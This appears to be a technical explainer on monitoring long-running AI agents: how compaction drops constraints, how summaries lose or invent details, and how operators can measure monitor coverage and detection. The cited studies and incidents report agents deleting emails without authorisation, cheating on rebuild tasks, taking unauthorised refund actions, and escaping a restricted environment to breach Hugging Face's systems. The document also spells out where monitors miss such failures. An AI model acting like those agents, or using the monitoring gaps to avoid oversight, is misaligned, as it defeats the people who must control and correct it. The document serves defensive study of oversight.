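An agent that compacts its transcript, usually because its context window is nearly full, must then work from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever compaction discards, including instructions about what the agent must not do, no longer reaches the model in later steps of the session.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction* with an agent that could read and delete emails. They told it to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. They then compacted the transcript and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

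The summaries kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%), and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. This is strong evidence that losing the instruction caused many of the deletions. It was probably not the only cause, because in at least one session the summary also described the task as deleting emails when the user had asked only for suggestions.

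Across a larger set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average. The researchers had inserted most of them into long, often stitched-together conversations, which may be harder than ordinary use. But summaries also lost constraints that were already in real software tasks, where no method kept more than 28.6%.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found better retention in 44 real coding sessions. The first compaction after an instruction kept 81% of the users' 269 constraints. The losses depended heavily on the kind of instruction:

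| Instruction | Example for the billing agent | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Fix the rounding of tax | 6.2% |
| How to work | Run the tests after every change | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | Do not open the customer files | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task. It can also use its own files to recover much of what it was building, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. This is a safety problem because the instructions that limit an agent's behaviour are among the first to disappear.

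In a second experiment, the agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Losses from repeated compaction can be far from independent. The first compaction kept 69% of the rules. If each later one had independently kept the same share, only about 3% of the rules would have been left after ten, but 36% were. Some of the difference probably comes from averaging models that keep most rules with models that keep almost none.

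An operator who looks only at the quality of the work may not notice the loss. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, task scores hardly changed when compaction happened earlier and therefore more often. But GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at reproducing research papers, where its score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 with the earliest compaction. The rules lost in compaction do not explain why agents in this experiment began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

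Summarising recent events also weakens their influence on what an agent does next. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared the next actions a model would choose from its full history with those it would choose from shortened versions. The difference was 0.149 when the model had an older summary plus the recent steps in full, 0.233 when the recent steps were part of the summary, and 0.289 when they were missing. Summarising the recent steps therefore increased the difference by 60% as much as deleting them did. The paper finds that tool failures and changes of goal are particularly affected, although these events should change what the agent does next.

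Summaries can also add false information, as the descriptions from natural language autoencoders do. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traces 44 failed runs and gives examples of summary entries with no basis in the earlier record. One summary listed a payment to Jennifer Powell as $531.00, which did not match the transactions, and the agent used that figure in its final total. Another added a task the user never requested.

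The most promising way to protect constraints is to store them outside the summary. Wang and colleagues' compaction study used a separate program to extract the user's constraints and add them to the compacted text. This preserved more than 90% of them. Training helps less. *CompactionRL* (2026) trained a model with compaction as part of its tasks, and the average quality of its summaries rose by 0.22 on a five-point scale.

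Shortening the text can lose constraints even when nothing is rewritten. In the email researchers' larger tests, a method that kept the last five turns word for word lost every constraint in most settings. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests instead that rewriting, rather than shortening, causes the loss. Its evidence is that agents solved as many software problems when a program replaced old tool results with placeholders as when a model summarised them. But Salle and colleagues note that both methods kept the original task prompt, so neither could lose its rules. The safer conclusion is that an operator should decide explicitly which text must survive.

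After compaction, the agent's current context gives a monitor only an incomplete record, so the operator should save each transcript before the summary replaces it. The monitor should also receive the user's original rules separately. Otherwise, it could have a record that the billing agent opened the customer files but no record that the user had forbidden it.

### Detection from full records and from summaries

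Experiments that compare full records with shorter ones have had mixed results. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into the work of a simulated support desk. Some of these faults left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge model that received only the user's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of those faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the runs without faults at the same rate because its input was identical. It therefore could not distinguish runs with these faults from runs without them, as the data-processing inequality requires.

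When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step of the agent's work, it flagged every fault of these types and raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs. The simulation was simple and each faulty run contained only one inserted error, so faults in a real session would be harder to detect. The comparison still shows that a short input can make detection impossible, and that a monitor's detection rate means little without its false alarm rate.

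However, a long record can overwhelm the reader. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to find the original cause of agents' failures, and its accuracy declined as the logs grew on the three benchmarks with the largest logs. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) found that its method worked best on logs of moderate complexity, because the simplest logs contained too little context and the most complex contained too much noise.

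Reorganising the record can make failures much easier to diagnose. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) represents a log as a graph of which events influenced which others. For failures at the fifth step or later, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the exact step 40.5% of the time with the graph and 10.8% with the raw log. The advantage was smaller with the newer Opus 5, which was already better at reading raw logs. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), models given a structured account of the agent's behaviour classified the type of failure correctly in 42% to 46% of cases, compared with 18% to 21% when they read the raw traces in a single pass.

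These results are consistent with the inequality, which limits a perfect reader who uses everything in the record. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) makes a similar distinction for reasoning text, between an ideal monitor and a practical one with limited capacity. A practical monitor might use only a tenth of what a log contains, so it could work better with a shorter version that has half the information, provided that the relevant half is kept.

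People have the same difficulty. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's steps, even when the steps were summarised. A better display may not solve this. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), which reviews such research, reports that an interface designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

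A reviewer can use a structured summary to find the part of the session that needs attention, then base any decision on the full record of that part. Checks for known dangers, such as opening the card file, should run on the full record from the start, since a program can search it in seconds.

### Five kinds of loss

Five kinds of information are especially easy to lose when a model summarises an agent's work. The examples below are invented entries from the billing agent's session.

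| Loss | Full record | Summary | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The agent ran the tests, then changed the code again | "Changed the code and ran the tests" | Did the final code pass? |
| Rare events | 299 routine calls and one that opened the card file | "Inspected project files" | Did the agent open customer data? |
| Exact commands | `rm -r logs/2026` | "Cleaned up old logs" | Which logs did it delete? |
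| Uncertainty | "Probably the tax module, but I have not tested this" | "Found the bug in the tax module" | How good was the evidence? |
| Links between distant steps | A web page at step 12 recommended a package that the agent installed at step 240 | "Researched the problem and installed a package" | Why did it choose that package? |

A summary can fairly easily preserve the order of steps. *GenMem* (2026) instructs the summarising model to write a numbered list of steps and identify the decisive ones. It also includes a field for weak evidence, so that the summary of a run containing only an answer does not suggest that the run followed a procedure.

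Having a program copy exact commands is safer than relying on a model to reproduce them. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prompts a model to copy certain kinds of text word for word and to preserve every constraint, even in its shortest summary. This may help, but Salle and colleagues also asked for constraints in their prompt, and many were still missing. Copying all 300 of the billing agent's commands would take little space, apart from a few long scripts.

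When a summary drops uncertainty, it can change which actions an agent treats as permitted. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes agents that merge notes from past sessions into a long-term memory. The merged note often keeps a claim but drops the limits on its use. For example, "a customer's email claims that refunds need no approval" could become "refunds need no approval". This kind of loss occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each note with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

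Links between distant steps are the hardest to keep, because the first step often looks unimportant until the second one happens. *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (2025) gives a model the nearby steps in full, more distant ones as short outcomes, and the rest as milestones. This works if the distant cause was important enough to become a milestone, but the web page at step 12 might not be. Recording which data each step used, as the operating-system tools described earlier do for files, would preserve some of these links without anyone having to judge their importance.

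### Keeping pointers to the original

A summary is much safer if the reader can return to the record behind each statement. The inequality then limits only readers who stop at the summary. An operator can set this up as follows:

1. Give every record a permanent identifier. A trace identifier and a span identifier together take 24 bytes, so the billing agent's 300 tool calls need about 7 kilobytes.
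2. Attach the relevant identifiers to each statement in the summary. If a statement has none, mark it as unsupported.
3. Have a program check that quoted commands, names and numbers appear in the cited records.
4. Carry the original identifiers into every higher-level summary, so that a monthly report can lead directly to a single tool call.
5. Keep the original for as long as anyone may rely on the summary, and store a digital fingerprint of it to reveal later changes.

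The third step would have caught the wrong payment of $531.00, but it would not catch a statement that misinterprets an accurate quotation. A person or a second model still has to check each statement against its quotation.

*Auditing Retrieval-Augmented LLM Hypotheses for Longitudinal Cell Painting Morphology* (2026) uses this kind of structure in biology. It summarises changes in cells over many weeks as three or four phases and cites the weekly observations behind each phase, so a reader can check both the order of the changes and the evidence for them.

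The UK AI Security Institute built a similar tool for long agent sessions. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes reports that show an agent's activities, token use and compactions on one timeline, with each label linked to the original text. The team applied the tool to a research task in which the agents generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work the main agent had delegated to sub-agents. The report showed that the agents had concentrated on operational work and on writing their paper, with little sign of a sustained effort to develop hypotheses, which a final score for the paper would not have revealed.

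Transect's labels can still be wrong. One built-in program classifies sub-agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. Transect can also have several models label the same passage, but Pilditch and colleagues caution that agreement between models doesn't make a label correct. Transect keeps the judging settings and results so that another reviewer can examine how a label was produced.

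Pointers are less helpful for finding omissions, because a reader has no link to an event that the summary leaves out. If a summary of the billing agent's session links to 30 of the 300 tool calls, a reviewer could also read a random sample of the other 270. If the sample contains a serious call that the summary left out, the operator should write a new summary from the original record, because adding that call to the old one would leave any other omissions in place.

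## Testing what the monitoring misses

Failures that a monitor misses produce no alerts, so an operator can estimate their number only by comparing the monitor's output with something that does not depend on the monitor, such as a supplier's bill, a planted event or a person's own reading of the record. Five tests make this kind of comparison.

| Test | What the operator learns | Result that signals trouble |
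|---|---|---|
| Count activity from an independent source | Coverage | The other source contains activity that the monitoring records lack |
| Insert harmless marked events | Where records get lost | A marked event never arrives, or arrives too late for anyone to act |
| Replay recorded incidents | Whether and when the monitor raises an alert | There is no alert, or it comes after the damage |
| Remove one stream at a time | How much detection depends on each stream | Detection collapses without one stream, or stays the same without a stream that should matter |
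| Re-read a random sample of unflagged sessions | How many bad sessions the monitor missed | The readers find a serious failure |

### The overall detection rate

The share of bad sessions that a monitoring system catches is

coverage × review fraction × detection rate

Suppose 1,000 of the software company's agent sessions go wrong in a year. The monitor receives 90% of sessions (its coverage), reviews 25% of those, and flags 80% of the bad ones it reviews. It therefore receives 900 of the bad sessions, reviews 225 and flags 180, so the overall detection rate is 18%. Of the 820 it misses, 100 never reached it, 675 reached it but went unreviewed, and only 45 were reviewed but not flagged.

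A perfect monitor would therefore raise the overall rate only to 22.5%, and full coverage only to 20%, while reviewing every session would raise it to 72%.

Each rate has to apply to bad sessions, which may differ from ordinary ones. If the 10% of activity outside the monitor's coverage contains half of the bad sessions, coverage of bad sessions is 50% and the overall rate falls to 10%.

Assumed rates can also be far too optimistic. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested detectors on live agent runs with inserted faults. One estimate of how much detection its system would recover fell from 82% to 43% when the paper replaced assumed rates with measured ones.

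### Counting activity from an independent source

To measure coverage, the operator needs a count from outside the monitoring system. For example, if the software company's model provider bills it for 200,000 model calls in a day and the monitoring store contains 180,000, coverage of model calls is 90%.

The next step is to find out which calls are missing. At 200 calls per session, the missing 20,000 could be 100 entire sessions or 20 calls from each of 1,000 sessions. In the first case, some team or tool is probably running without any recording. In the second, the recorder is probably dropping events, perhaps during bursts.

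Duplicate records can hide missing ones when the operator compares only totals. If a system makes 200,000 calls and the recorder loses 20,000 of them but stores another 20,000 twice, the recorder's total still matches the provider's. The operator should match individual request identifiers where the bill or the provider's usage records include them.

Other kinds of activity have to be checked against other sources. A database's own log can show reads of customer data that are missing from the agent's records, and a firewall can show calls to a second model provider that don't appear on the first provider's bill. For the delivery robot, the operator could compare the wheel counter with the distance covered by the stored records. If the counter shows 12 kilometres and the records cover 11, one kilometre of travel went unrecorded.

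A coverage figure also depends on which activity the operator includes. According to Blockchain News, an earlier OpenAI monitoring system for internal agents covered more than 99.9% of traffic, with a few custom and local setups left out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) more cautiously describes coverage before the incident as "a significant majority" of internal coding-agent use and many of the frontier training runs. Outside reviewers later found that part of OpenAI's internal traffic had gone unmonitored.

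None of these figures covered the internal cybersecurity evaluations in which the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 began. OpenAI was not running its reasoning-text monitors on those evaluations, so the monitors' coverage and overall detection rate there were both zero, however well they worked elsewhere. Comparing a list of every place where the company runs its models with a list of every place where it runs monitors would have exposed the gap.

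### Inserting marked events

A marked event is a harmless action that the operator can recognise later. For example, a test script could have the billing agent's command tool open an empty decoy file with a random name. The operator notes the name and the time, then looks for them at each stage from capture to response.

Suppose the operator configures the monitor to treat any access to a decoy file as suspicious, then plants 100 of these events. The tool-call record contains 97 of them and the central store 96. The monitor reviews 24 and flags 19, and 12 alerts reach an engineer. The largest loss occurs because the monitor reviews only 25% of stored events, a fraction the operator chose. The seven lost alerts are more worrying, because everyone involved probably assumed that a flagged event reaches somebody.

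The operator should plant test events in sub-agents, scripts and scheduled jobs, during both busy and quiet periods. A robot's operator could put a card with a printed code beside the robot's route and check that the stored images show it. If the operator plants 100 events and all of them are recorded, the true loss rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence.

Decoy files mainly test whether records arrive. Testing the monitor's judgement requires realistic failures, and Diario TI reports that OpenAI uses simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts for this. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that this was partly because it had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol. An operator who changes the model behind a monitor should therefore adjust the instructions and repeat the tests.

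A fixed set of planted failures also becomes less useful as developers fix the monitor's mistakes on it. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for new ways to make a model misbehave, which also tests whether its safeguards still detect the misbehavior.

### A benchmark of ten planted faults

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li et al., August 2026) presents a benchmark that tests how well language models diagnose faults from an agent's trace. Its 275 traces come from five applications in which several agents work together, such as one that writes database queries and one that drafts books. Each application ran 11 times on each of five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten faults.

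The program that inserted each fault noted the fault's type and, if it had one, its location in a separate record. Zhang and colleagues removed all signs of the insertion from the traces and checked that each fault had taken effect. They then asked five language models to rank the most likely explanations, including "no fault". For each type of fault, the table shows in how many of 25 traces the correct fault was among a model's first three choices.

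| Fault | What happened | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Best of the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | A tool returned an error | 24 | 25 |
| Agent timeout | A request to another agent timed out | 23 | 23 |
| Slow tool | A tool's reply came about 15 seconds late | 11 | 11 |
| Slow agent | Another agent's reply came about 15 seconds late | 7 | 13 |
| Loop | The agent repeated an identical tool call | 2 | 12 |
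| Wrong tool | A call went to a different tool | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong agent | A task went to a different agent | 10 | 10 |
| Context overflow | An oversized response entered the model's context | 0 | 8 |
| Corrupted output | The content of a tool's reply changed | 4 | 5 |
| Guardrail bypass | A safety check passed a request it should have blocked | 1 | 1 |

DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model in the test, ranked the correct fault first in 24.8% of faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It identified the responsible component in 31% of the traces where the fault had a location, and both the fault and the component in 22%. It recognised 22 of the 25 fault-free traces as fault-free.

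These scores measure diagnosis, so they understate how often a model would raise some kind of alarm. A model that mistakes a slow tool for a failed one has still detected a problem. The low score on loops also reflects a weakness in the models more than a gap in the records. The traces included a count of identical calls, so a simple rule could have found the loops, but Zhang and colleagues left rule-based detectors for later work.

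Guardrail bypass is harder to detect because a false approval looks exactly like a real one. The researchers also gave some models a fault-free trace of the same task for comparison. This raised one model's score on context overflow by 55 percentage points and on slow tools by 35, but did not raise its score on guardrail bypass. To detect a bypass, the monitor would need the policy that the safety check was supposed to enforce, so that it could judge the request itself.

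When the researchers repeated the DeepSeek test, overall accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, but the model's first choice differed in 48% of cases. An operator who tests a monitor on a single incident should therefore run the test several times before trusting the result.

### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

In a replay, the operator sends the records of a past incident to the current monitor in their original order. At each point, the monitor should receive only what was available at that moment. When it raises an alert matters as much as whether it raises one. The operator should also run the monitor on ordinary sessions with the same settings, since a monitor that flags everything would pass any replay.

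OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents among the ways the company evaluates its monitoring. OpenAI replayed the July activity with the layered system described earlier. According to The Tribune, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems. In the real incident, OpenAI says, the security alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

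The replay is good evidence that the records contained enough information for an early warning. It is weaker evidence about the next incident, because the company ran the test itself, after the fact, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

Hindsight may also have helped. During its investigation, OpenAI made its monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. If the replayed system included those improvements, its developers had partly built it to pass this test. OpenAI could address this by also replaying the incident with the monitors as they were in early July, or by testing the new system on incidents its developers have not studied.

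The incident may also have been easier to detect than most. It involved about 1,200 agents and lasted for days, so a monitor could miss most of the warning signs and still raise an alert. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* found that detection depends heavily on how much activity follows a fault. At the same false alarm budget, the detection rate was 38% on a set of agent runs that typically had four steps after the fault and 57% on a set that typically had eight. Among runs with similar numbers of steps after the fault, the rates were 53% and 56%.

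An early alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to interrupt the agents, but Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team noticed disallowed internet access and messages between agents, but the people leading the response to a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was.

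The 30-hour margin could also disappear during the 63-hour weekend gap in paging described earlier. A full test would therefore send the replayed alert to the people on duty, without telling them it is a test, and measure how long they take to stop the simulated activity.

A recording also can't show how the agents would have reacted to an intervention, such as what they would have tried next if the monitor had blocked their first connection. OpenAI has a partial solution, developed for comparing models, in which a model continues from a point in a recorded session while a second model simulates its tools' replies. The agent can then make new choices, but inconsistencies in the simulated replies may reveal that the situation is artificial and change its behaviour.

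### The September 2026 case

In the live September case described earlier, OpenAI's monitors flagged a model's internet access within 15 minutes. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the team could therefore investigate while the training run was still under way. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen its safeguards.

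This is better evidence than the replay in one respect, because the monitors had to recognise the problem without their developers knowing the outcome in advance. It also tested the human response. But it is a single case, and calculating a detection rate also requires counting the misses. If the monitors had missed another escape that month and nobody else had noticed it, OpenAI could not have reported it.

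### Removing one stream at a time

To find out what each stream contributes, an operator can run the monitor on a set of sessions with known outcomes, then repeat the test with one stream missing. The operator should adjust the alarm threshold each time to keep the false alarm rate the same. Otherwise, a monitor that flags more sessions when it has less information might appear to improve.

The results for 100 bad sessions of the billing agent might look like this:

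| Streams available | Bad sessions detected |
|---|---|
| All | 80 |
| All except the text of commands | 41 |
| All except the operating system's log | 62 |
| All except reasoning text | 77 |
| All except permission records | 80 |

The monitor depends heavily on the text of commands, so the operator should protect that stream and set up an alert in case it stops. Removing the permission records made no difference. The monitor may not use them, the test sessions may not include any misuse of permissions, or another stream may contain the same information. The operator can test the last explanation by removing both streams together. If detection drops only when both are missing, each was backing up the other.

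The operator should test separately whether the monitoring can detect a failure and whether it can reveal the cause, because the two can depend on different records. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) demonstrated this with 216 faulty traces and 96 clean ones. In each faulty trace, an agent chose the wrong record early on, later steps correctly carried out that choice, and a final check reported the mismatch. The billing agent would make this kind of mistake if it picked the wrong invoice template at step 12, edited it without error and failed a test at step 240.

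Zhu and Pu tested five language models with different parts of the trace removed. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is 100% when there are no false alarms or misses and falls as either increases.

| Available records | Detection (F1 score) | Correct step identified as the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Not compared here | 33.8–97.2% |
| Metadata, or only fields compatible with OpenTelemetry or OpenInference | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
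| Everything except the content of the agent's decisions | Not compared here | 0% |

An operator who measured only detection would conclude that the metadata-only records were almost perfect, then find after an incident that nobody could trace its cause. Detection was also unusually easy in this test because a final check exposed every fault. Many real failures have no such check, so operators would probably detect far fewer of them from metadata alone.

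Zhu and Pu designed the faulty traces in pairs. The mistake began at a different step in each trace, but the two traces become identical when the decisions are missing. Even an ideal reader could then expect to be right only half the time, and should answer that the evidence is insufficient. In a related test on ambiguous traces, instructions to check the evidence first reduced unsupported answers from three of the models by 12.5 to 48.6 percentage points, but the other two still named a single origin every time. A monitor that has lost a data stream may therefore give a confident explanation instead of reporting that the evidence is insufficient.

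### Re-reading unflagged sessions

The other tests mostly cover failures that somebody has already thought of or found. People can uncover unfamiliar failures by reading a random sample of the sessions the monitor did not flag. OpenAI uses a random 5% sample for its AI reviewer for a similar purpose, but human readers can also find mistakes that both the probes and the AI reviewer make.

Suppose the software company runs 30,000 sessions in a month. The monitor flags 300, and staff confirm that 60 of these are bad. They then re-read 300 of the remaining 29,700 and find one bad session. The best estimate is that the monitor missed 99, which gives a detection rate of

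60 ÷ (60 + 99) = 38%

The estimate is very uncertain because the sample contains only one bad session. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 3 to 550, so the detection rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 95%. Even if the sample contained no bad sessions, up to 295 missed sessions would still be compatible with that result at 95% confidence.

If the sample includes sessions the monitor never reviewed, the result reflects both the share of sessions reviewed and the monitor's detection rate in those sessions. To measure only what the monitor misses in sessions it reviews, staff should sample only from sessions it reviewed and passed. Neither sample can include sessions that left no record, so the operator still needs the independent count.

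Reading a billing-agent session in full takes about 35 hours, so the readers need search tools and summaries linked to the original records. Even if these tools cut the time to an hour per session, the sample of 300 would take one person almost two months of full-time work. The company could read more of the sessions that scored just below the alarm threshold, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. It should still choose part of the sample at random, because a monitor may give its lowest scores to failures it does not recognise.

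Readers miss some failures too. The company can measure how often by mixing in 20 sessions with known failures, without telling the readers which they are. If the readers find 16, they recognise about 80% of failures, and the estimate of 99 missed sessions rises to about 124.

Employee reports provide another check. If employees independently report 20 bad sessions and the monitor had flagged 15 of them, its estimated detection rate is 75%. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI's earlier monitor caught every interaction that employees had reported, along with others they had not. But employees tend to report conspicuous failures, such as deleted files, which a monitor is also more likely to catch. A monitor that catches every reported failure could therefore still have a much lower detection rate for failures that nobody noticed.
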